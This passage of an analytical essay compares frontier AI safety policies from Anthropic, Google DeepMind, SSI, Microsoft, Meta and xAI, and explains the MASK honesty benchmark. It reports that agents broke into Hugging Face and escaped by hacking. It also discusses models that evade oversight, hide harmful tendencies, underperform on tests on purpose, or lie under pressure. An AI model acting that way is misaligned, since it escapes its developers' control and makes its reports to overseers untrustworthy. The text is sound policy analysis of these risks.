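He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

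His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law or other legal obstacles stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

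Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compares studying alignment in that period's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises. He believes an extra year or two before AI becomes critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

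### Five principles for a law

The November essay turned this plan into an outline for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei wants a law to contain at least five elements:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
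- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to let them in.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing.** Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

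He also wants the government to be able to block a release, or even internal training, that poses "an unacceptable risk to the public". That wording leaves the limit to be decided later, but the government would have the power to refuse, and Anthropic's own policy gives no checker that power.

The speed limit is the most precise of the five. Amodei proposes an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. At one end of the spectrum he describes, companies already use AI for routine work such as writing code to filter data. At the other, AI would build its successor, and that one the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far. The wait is meant to draw a line somewhere between these two.

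Deciding which models are significantly more capable than the last one is harder than counting 60 days, because a company could release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them qualified. OpenAI's perplexity score might help as a trigger. Someone would also have to separate capabilities research from safety research, which is difficult because the same experiment can serve both.

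### The 14-day wait and the delayed model

As an experiment, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to competition and investors. Amodei has said Anthropic's wait may get longer.

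The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and to move staff, including some senior capabilities researchers, to alignment and security. It will delay further if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

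The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how long these steps would delay dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the pretraining delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the January run will presumably start with better methods than a November run would have.

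Waiting before each new model is put to work in research has a larger effect, because the delays add up over several generations.

| Wait after each model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the waits continue throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from one group's model, so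 they don't independently confirm each other.

They do suggest that the proposal falls well short of Amodei's aim of an extra year or two. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would require a wait of roughly six months. Amodei's proposal would let an agency set a wait that long, but Anthropic's 14 days are far shorter. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After reading the new essay, he changed the lower speed from 50 to 85.

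The two-to-three-day estimate is less damning than it sounds, because it measures only how long the danger was postponed and leaves out what Anthropic did with the time. Closing 18,000 security holes may be worth more than a few days' postponement. Whether the delay made the next model safer is a separate question, which would be easier to answer if Anthropic had said beforehand what it needed to see by January.

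### A draft bill with a number in it

Anthropic had proposed a law before the November essay. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework under which frontier developers would test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks. In October, Politico described a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to US lawmakers (summarised in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026).

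Under the draft, the government could seek to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon that the model created or released, from a cyberattack, or from the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically. If they found such a risk, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

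This comes closer to a complete criterion than anything else Anthropic has proposed, because it specifies the harm, a limit, a checker and a consequence. Any threshold for government action implies an acceptable number of deaths, although critics accused the company of dictating one. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, already uses the same two figures to define catastrophic risk. These figures are also far stricter than OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm", which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries.

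The word "imminent" is a bigger problem than the bill's figure of 50 deaths. If evaluators put the chance that a model will escape and kill 5,000 people at 2% a year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, twice that figure, yet a judge could reasonably find that the danger was not imminent. The draft sets no probability that would settle the case. If a model might escape its developer's control, waiting until the danger is imminent could also mean waiting too long.

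The draft would have overridden some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft not clearly better than passing no law, because it would have displaced so much state law. Amodei's position in November was more demanding. He wrote that federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can add to, and his test of "unacceptable risk" doesn't require the danger to be imminent.

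### How small is "very small"?

Amodei gives no figure for the risk he is aiming at, and people could reasonably use "very small" for chances that differ by a factor of thousands. Most people would call a 1% chance of rain very small, for example. But if AI had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, the risk to each person would be 100 times the level that British nuclear regulators call "unacceptable". The chance would have to be about one in a million each year to match the level they call "broadly acceptable".

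He would also have to choose what to count. If each model carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe and the industry builds 20 such models, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2%, assuming the risks are independent. Amodei's "very small" covers every developer, so Anthropic would have to decide how much of the total risk its own models may account for. The airliner rule was set in a similar way, by dividing an overall target among 100 possible failures.

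A company can set a limit on risk without being able to estimate the risk accurately. It can say that it wouldn't knowingly accept more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, and then argue with its reviewers about whether the evidence shows that the risk is below that limit. Anthropic may still have good reasons for not publishing a number, since there is no accident record from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a precise figure might be false precision. But with only "low" and "very low" to go on, a reader can't tell whether August's rating is still consistent with "very small".

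Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely and adds, in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He likewise names no finding that would change his mind. Taken literally, the promise applies only if Anthropic concludes that AI cannot be built safely. Failed attempts at alignment rarely prove that, because a researcher can reasonably hope that the next one will work, however many have failed.

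A trigger tied to particular results would be more useful. For instance, Anthropic could agree to stop training stronger models if its auditors repeatedly failed to find harmful goals that colleagues had planted in test models, or if the same kind of sabotage persisted through three generations of models despite attempts to fix it. Either result would show that Anthropic didn't yet know how to build safe AI, though not that doing so is impossible, and that seems reason enough to stop for a while.

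### Whether good practice is enough

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic can reach "very small" by the route Amodei describes, which combines "operational excellence" (careful work and strong safeguards) with a moderate amount of caution. Mowshowitz grants that developers can make the risks much worse by doing the job badly, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts the same will hold for superintelligence without arguing for it. If it doesn't, a company could do all of this well and still lose control.

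Anthropic's own documents give this some support. The company doesn't guarantee the safety of AI that can automate research, and its 2026 Public Benefit Report lists "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" as a goal (Anthropic, 2026). Amodei could answer that he wants a slower pace because those problems are still open. The two then disagree about how hard the problems are, which nobody can know yet. But the eleven-month gap in the classifiers suggests that Anthropic hasn't fully achieved operational excellence either.

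Amodei nevertheless opposes a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that stopping would forgo large benefits, such as cures for diseases. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that China is usually 6 to 12 months behind the American laboratories, which leaves room for some caution but not for a long stop.

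Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He expects making the risk very small to take many years of slower development. The United States can't slow down for that long by itself without being overtaken, so it needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States was serious about an agreement, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

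Lifland's pause would end if China refused to stop, which partly answers Amodei's worry about authoritarian states. The pause would still use up some of the American lead during the talks, and a lead of 6 to 12 months leaves little time to negotiate a treaty and work out how to verify it. But if Lifland is right that alignment will take years, laboratories that follow Amodei's plan and slow down by a few months will reach superintelligence before they know how to align it.

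## Google DeepMind: safety as the absence of severe harm

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has a narrower aim than benefiting all of humanity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out the laboratory's plan for building AGI that avoids "severe harm", which the paper defines as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity".

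A promise to avoid a harm is easier to test than a promise of benefit, because one clear case of the harm breaks it. But Shah and colleagues don't specify how many deaths or how much damage would count as severe, whereas OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. It is therefore unclear whether a cyberattack that closed one country's hospitals for a week would meet their definition.

Google DeepMind leaves out lesser harms because severe ones call for a different method. A developer can address most risks after seeing what goes wrong in use, but it has to act before an incident that damages humanity as a whole.

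### Planning for Level 4

The plan assumes "Exceptional AGI", which is Level 4 on a scale that Morris and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2023. A system at this level does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The comparison is with people who have the skill, so a Level 4 translator would rank with the top 1% of translators. Levels 2 and 3 use the 50th and 90th percentiles, and a Level 5 system outperforms everyone.

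This standard is much higher than the "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues and clearer than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", but it still needs a list of the tasks that "a wide range" covers.

The choice of level also limits what the plan covers. Shah and colleagues include AI agents, reasoning and some aspects of recursive self-improvement. They leave for later "goal drift", a change over time in what a system pursues, and any new risks from superintelligence. They do so even though they see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at the human level and find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030.

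### Four sources of harm

Shah and colleagues sort the ways AI could cause harm into four areas:

- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the AI to do harm, such as helping to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. For example, it gives answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to human checking.
- Mistakes: the AI doesn't realise that it will cause harm. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
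- Structural risks: harm arises from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it.

The areas overlap. A misaligned AI might, for instance, recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that the list is complete.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It excludes mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when nobody is trying to defeat it. DeepMind argues that this engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, but concedes that this is partly because "severe" is such a high bar. The plan excludes structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a developer can't create.

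Leaving structural risks out of a technical paper is reasonable. The case for leaving out mistakes is weaker, because AI mistakes may not resemble human ones. A tired engineer might make an error once at one power station, but copies of a model share the same blind spots, so they could make that error at hundreds of stations on the same day.

The line between a mistake and misalignment also depends on what the AI knew, which is hard to observe. If the grid agent knew about the maintenance and overloaded the line anyway, the same blackout would count as misalignment. Google DeepMind reduces this problem by using "know" very broadly, to include even an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training. Its plan therefore probably covers many failures that look like mistakes.

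### Preparing before the evidence is in

OpenAI wants to learn from gradual release, whereas Shah and colleagues start with harms for which such learning would come too late. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a developer has to prepare safeguards before it has clear evidence that models have the dangerous abilities. They choose to prepare early, even for risks that don't yet look likely. However, they prioritize risks for which they can foresee how the necessary abilities might arise, and leave more speculative ones to future research.

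Google DeepMind's approach depends on AI improving fairly smoothly. Its researchers assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general ability won't jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that holds, they can test their methods on each generation of models and plan only for the next few increases in scale. They think they would very likely miss some major problem if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to systems that made all human work obsolete.

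The continuity assumption is about how ability rises with inputs such as effort, and it doesn't limit how fast ability rises over time. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that recursive self-improvement will cause runaway acceleration. Ability could then rise smoothly with effort but enormously within a few months, so a developer could run out of time even if the assumption holds.

For this reason, they favour safeguards that developers can quickly add to existing training methods, and expect AI to take over more of the safety work. Some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time.

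### A plan without a pass mark

The plan aims to prevent misuse by protecting models from theft, training them to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse, and limiting who can use dangerous abilities. It has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that shares their aims, using AI to help people judge its work. They then treat the finished model as an untrusted insider, monitoring what it does and restricting what it can access, in case the training failed.

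A developer could carry out every measure in a plan of this kind, however thorough, and still not know whether the model was safe enough to release.

The paper comes closest to a test when it describes two kinds of safety case, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. In the first, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. In the second, the model has the ability, and the developer uses the results of attacks by its own testers to argue that the safeguards reduce the risk to "adequate levels". The paper doesn't define "adequate". It says testers can already measure how hard it is to access a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research.

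Google DeepMind calls its approach "exploratory", expects it to change, and describes technical solutions as only half of the picture, with governance and agreed standards as the other half. So it would be unfair to fault the paper for not being a standard. But Google still has to decide whether its next model is acceptable to release before the research is finished.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

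Google makes those decisions under its Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from May 2024. The current edition is version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026 (Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). It was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

Google DeepMind's framework is meant to address severe risks from a few abilities. The company's website describes it more broadly, as a way to keep its most advanced models "reliable, thoroughly tested, and aligned with human values".

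Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around critical capability levels. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe.

| Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
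|---|---|---|
| Weapons, critical | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
| Weapons, tracked | Help the same people enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | Not specified |
| Cyberattack, critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
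| Manipulation, critical | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understand its situation and get around basic oversight, so that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | Not specified |
| Research acceleration, critical | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
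| Research automation, critical | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation, for protecting model weights. Google added level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 with extra defences against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

The terms are confusing because Shah and colleagues defined severe harm in 2025 as harm that is "significant" for humanity, but in 2026 Google used "significant" for a lesser category. A researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, welcomes the new tracked levels in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but objects that Google doesn't explain how the two kinds of harm differ in practice.

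Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Faster progress shortens the warning. Suppose an alert normally comes six months ahead. If progress became seven times as fast, as METR found for OpenAI's pretraining scores, the warning would shrink to less than four weeks. Google has allowed for this, and may test more often or move the thresholds if the warning becomes too short.

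### From a test result to a decision

The critical level for weapons shows how much of the process depends on judgement. A new model that might help someone make a biological weapon would go through roughly these steps:

1. Google tests the model, giving it tools and extra computing power so as not to underestimate what others could build with it. Google combines the results with expert opinion to decide whether the model has reached the alert threshold. *No number: the score that sets off the alert.*
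2. If it has, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and makes a response plan. If the risks seem acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the level, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold. *No number: how far away counts as distant.*
3. Google decides whether the model has reached the critical level, compared with a world that has no generative AI. *No number: the attackers' resources, the added harm, or the scale at which harm is severe.*
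4. Google adds safeguards, tries to break them, and estimates how much risk remains. *No number: the share of attacks that the safeguards have to stop.*
5. Staff write a safety case, and "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *No number: the risk that counts as acceptable.*

When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced version 3.0, it promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Step 5 is such a determination, but Google hasn't published the rule behind it. In its glossary, Google says the capability levels determine what risk is acceptable, but they can't do that on their own because they describe what a model can do, not the remaining risk.

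Google's reason is that the science is young. Google expects "some level of subjective analysis" in its assessments and says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". In its framework report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google called its estimates of harm from these weapons "highly uncertain". Google could still publish a pass mark for step 4, because its researchers say they can measure how hard the safeguards are to break.

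The baseline for comparison also changes partway through. At step 3, Google uses a strict baseline, a world without generative AI. At step 5, it may also consider other companies' models, and if similar ones are already public with few safeguards, it considers the added risk "likely low". Google can therefore find a model dangerous and still release it because similarly dangerous models are already public.

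This reasoning makes sense for a single release. But if three companies use it in turn, each can correctly conclude that it adds little risk, and none has to judge whether the total risk is tolerable. The argument also no longer holds if the careless rival fixes its model. Google says it will watch for changes that invalidate an assessment. A rival's improvement ought to count as one, but Google doesn't list it.

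Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't have to announce such a decision or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even the security levels are only recommendations, and Google may accept weaker protection if it matches what others give similar models.

### Who approves the response

Google never names the "appropriate governance function". In its three-sentence section on governance, it says that responsibilities are clearly allocated and that it has escalation procedures. The GovAI researcher points out that readers can't tell from this who makes which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic at least name the people or committees that decide.

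Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would also transfer in September from DeepMind to the division that handles public policy and government relations. One argument for the move is that Shah and colleagues recommend separating the people who attack safeguards from those who build them, to avoid shared blind spots. But a policy division has its own interest in what regulators hear, and a separate team is a useful check only if someone has to act on its findings.

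Outsiders have no guaranteed role. Google may involve them "as needed", and it "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. In practice, outsiders seem to do more than this requires. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

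### Misalignment and manipulation

Earlier editions treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory subject. Version 3.1 combines it with AI research and places the first trigger at the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Google must act when it "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control, which is a usefully cautious standard because it doesn't require proof that the model would do so.

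Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including from its own staff's use of the model. If that risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. But Google may instead accept the model if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. That judgment is hard to rely on, because a model at this level can get around basic oversight, so it might also be able to hide such tendencies. The Argon report includes a section on deliberate underperformance in weapons tests, so Google is at least looking for one form of the problem.

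There is a second gap higher up. Google expects misalignment to become a severe risk at the two research levels, and sets no other critical level for it. The critical level for cyberattacks covers people who misuse a model, not a model that acts on its own. A model that was very good at hacking and hiding but poor at AI research would therefore never reach a critical level for misalignment. That combination is plausible, given that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped by hacking.

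Google still tracks manipulation, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. The level is exploratory, and Google warns that it may change substantially. Google recommends no more than security level 2+ because it expects this harm to develop more slowly and thinks society can defend itself. The definition leaves testers to decide, among other things, which settings are "high stakes" and how much a belief has to change. Google's assessment of Argon against this level takes up about 11 pages of the report, more than the equivalent assessments for weapons and cyberattacks combined.

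### Gemini 4 and the conditions for going on

Google's rules restrict release much more than development. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, safeguards against misuse must be good enough only before outsiders get the model. For the research levels, they must also be good enough before risky internal uses, such as automating AI research, but Google says this is not required for "further development". Adequate security is the only condition for continuing to train a model that could replace a research team. Google recommends level 4 security for such a model, but adds that the whole field must adopt it.

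Google DeepMind handled Gemini 4 Argon more cautiously than that might suggest. On 30 September 2026, Google withheld the model, then its most powerful, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two weeks later, Dragan and Popa, who had both worked on the 2025 plan, presented the company's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

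Restricting access is consistent with the framework, in which a small, private release may be acceptable when a public one isn't. Google doesn't specify there what has to improve before it can widen access.

The missing number currently matters most for the research acceleration level. In the Argon report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

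Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so METR could at least argue with the company about whether the pace had doubled. Google's threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", so outsiders can't tell how large a speedup would trigger the stricter rules.

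## Safe Superintelligence, Microsoft, Meta and xAI: four other definitions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe at length how they look for danger, but none has published how much remaining risk it would accept. xAI, which makes the Grok models, published such limits in 2025 and removed them in 2026. Safe Superintelligence, Microsoft and Meta have relied more on broad statements of purpose.

### Safe Superintelligence and the nuclear comparison

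Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left in May 2024 and soon started Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the "trust and safety" teams that moderate content for internet companies (GZERO Media's *What is safe superintelligence*). He had made the same comparison earlier, saying that a reactor must not melt down even in an earthquake (*Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*). Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence* quotes his minimum requirement that the system "will not harm humanity at a large scale". Like Google DeepMind's "severe harm", this rules out a kind of disaster without defining how large the disaster must be.

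SSI would have to do more than that to meet the standard implied by the nuclear comparison. Engineers first decide how strong an earthquake a reactor must survive, then show that the reactor would shut down and its fuel would stay cool. SSI would similarly need to choose which events its system must withstand. These might include someone stealing the model and stripping out its safety training, or a monitoring system failing for a week without anyone noticing.

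SSI's founding statement contains no such list. The company wants to make its AI more capable as fast as it can while keeping safety ahead of capability, but it doesn't say how it would measure either, so its staff couldn't use this plan to decide whether to stop a training run. The statement also doesn't explain how SSI would show that the finished system was safe, or to whom. SSI isn't among the twelve developers covered by METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis of published safety frameworks.

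Sutskever gave a reason for leaving the tests open in a September 2024 interview (The Star's *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024)). He compared SSI's research to climbing a new mountain, and said that everything known about AI would change at the top and that the most important safety work would happen then. If he is right, a detailed test written in 2024 would be designed for the wrong kind of system.

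That doesn't explain why SSI has no limit on risk. The British limits on the risk of death from a nuclear plant don't depend on how the reactor works, and SSI could likewise decide what chance of large-scale harm it would accept before knowing what it will build.

SSI originally planned to sell nothing until it had a safe superintelligence. This would protect it from the pressure to rush out products, but outsiders would have no earlier models to examine. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, have learned much from running reactors, including accidents. Sutskever has since moved some way towards OpenAI's view. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually.

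### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI once barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and set a numerical cap on the computing power it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called this "a big limitation". After these restrictions ended, he announced a superintelligence team in November 2025.

Microsoft's team aims to build "humanist superintelligence". Suleyman (2025) introduced the idea in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* by asking what kind of AI the world really wants. On Microsoft's website, he defines it as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity".

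Microsoft's definition covers control, alignment and benefit, but a system could meet all three criteria and still be unsafe in the engineers' sense. A diagnostic model that obeyed its doctors and helped most patients could still miss so many cancers that the risk would be unacceptable. The words "designed to" also weaken the definition, because they describe what Microsoft intends the system to do, which it may fail to do.

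In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an article for Project Syndicate, Suleyman (2025) says that Microsoft shouldn't simply build a system that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself", and that AI must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

Both would be hard to apply before something went wrong. A system that improved itself through five generations and then stopped wouldn't have improved endlessly, although it might be far beyond anyone's control by then. Anthropic and Google set their thresholds for automated research much earlier, at the point where AI speeds up the work or can replace the researchers. No test could show in advance that Microsoft would keep its promise of "forever", although a single rebellion would prove it broken.

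Suleyman's preference for "domain-specific" superintelligence is more useful. A system that can only read medical scans has few ways to seize control of anything, and testers could check that it was unable to write software or plan a cyberattack. But Microsoft would have to decide where each domain ends, and a narrow system can still be dangerous, since one that was superhuman at designing drugs might be just as good at designing poisons.

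Microsoft says it will put human control ahead of maximum capability, according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). The article also quotes Suleyman's view that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". Giving up capability would be a real sacrifice in a race with other laboratories, though Microsoft hasn't specified how much it would give up, or for how much control.

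Any test would belong in Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, one of the twelve policies that METR analysed. The 2025 version says Microsoft will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, but Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient. Under the old deal, OpenAI had a commercial interest in holding Microsoft to the cap on computing power, whereas nobody outside Microsoft is in a comparable position to enforce its promise to pause.

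### Meta's personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out the company's aim in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter published in July 2025. He wants everyone to have a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasts this with a future in which a few organisations direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. He acknowledges that superintelligence will raise new safety concerns and says Meta will have to be careful about which models it releases openly.

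On this view, the main danger is that too few people will hold too much power, a harm OpenAI's Charter also names. Giving everyone a capable assistant could make it harder for a government or company to dominate everyone else, provided Meta doesn't keep control of the assistants itself. But it would also give capable assistants to people who want to hurt others. If a billion people had such an assistant and one in a million of them wanted to commit mass murder, a thousand would-be murderers would have superintelligent help.

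A defender of Zuckerberg's view could answer that the other 999,999,000 people would have superintelligent help too. That is a good answer for harms that are easy to defend against, such as phishing, because an assistant can screen its owner's email. But the answer is weak for an engineered virus, which one person might release and everyone else would need months to vaccinate against.

Meta dealt with this problem separately, in the Frontier AI Framework it published in February 2025. The framework started from catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. One was the automated takeover, from start to finish, of a company network protected to the best current standards. For each outcome, Meta worked out scenarios that could lead to it, then asked how much a model would contribute:

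| Risk level | The model's contribution | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help with any scenario | Release with suitable safeguards |
| High | Significant help, but not enough to carry a scenario out | Don't release, and reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Stop development |

This is close to the order that Koessler and colleagues recommend, in which a developer first defines the harm and then works back to the ability that could cause it. Meta also set a clear response for each level, including halting development. But it didn't quantify "significant", and the word "uniquely" made the top level hard to reach. If a rival's model could already carry out the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable it.

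The 2025 framework also had no category for loss of control and no test of the letter's central promise to spread power. To show that it was spreading power, a developer would have to measure something else, such as whether users could move their assistant to another company, or whether the assistant ever put the company's interests ahead of theirs. Meta's ranking by outside reviewers did improve during 2026, from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

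### xAI's two numbers

Elon Musk's xAI became SpaceXAI after joining his rocket company, SpaceX. In October 2026, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, because President Trump wanted people to say "Super Intelligence" (Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Its safety frameworks use the original name, xAI.

The first was a draft from February 2025, in which xAI (2025) promised an update within three months. The finished *Risk Management Framework* is dated 20 August. In it, xAI (2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a model:

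- For misuse, the model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- For loss of control, it must have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK.

In December, xAI (2025) renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, kept both limits, and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk.

The first limit directly addresses the harm it is meant to prevent, since a model that doesn't answer questions about making weapons is less useful to someone who wants to make one. But xAI didn't specify whether the limit applied to ordinary questions or to attacks, which could decide whether a model passed. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the filter that screens such questions missed 3% of those on biology, but 20% when testers added text designed to trick it. These results don't necessarily show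 a breach, because the model behind the filter might have refused some of the questions that got through.

### What MASK measures

The second limit depends on a test in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), designed to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that gives a wrong date it believes is right is inaccurate but honest, whereas a model that knows the right date and gives another is lying.

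Suppose the subject is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has three steps:

1. A tester puts the model under pressure to give a false answer. For instance, the tester might ask it to write a press statement for a client who needs the rate to have been below 5%.
2. The tester asks about the rate neutrally, three times, to find out what the model believes. For yes-or-no facts there are two further, indirect questions.
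3. A second AI model works out what each answer asserts, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

Ren and colleagues count a model as lying if its answer under pressure conflicts with what it believes. If the model dodges the question or has no consistent belief, they record this separately and don't count it as a lie. They don't count misleading omissions as lies either.

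The public version of the test has 1,000 items, and the researchers hold back another 500 to detect models that have merely learned the public ones. They tested 30 leading models, and none of those whose results they plotted was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, the highest rate in the published comparison. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

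### Passing at 49%

xAI released a model that scored just under its limit. Grok 4.1 Thinking, from November 2025, had a dishonesty rate of 49%, up from 43% for Grok 4.

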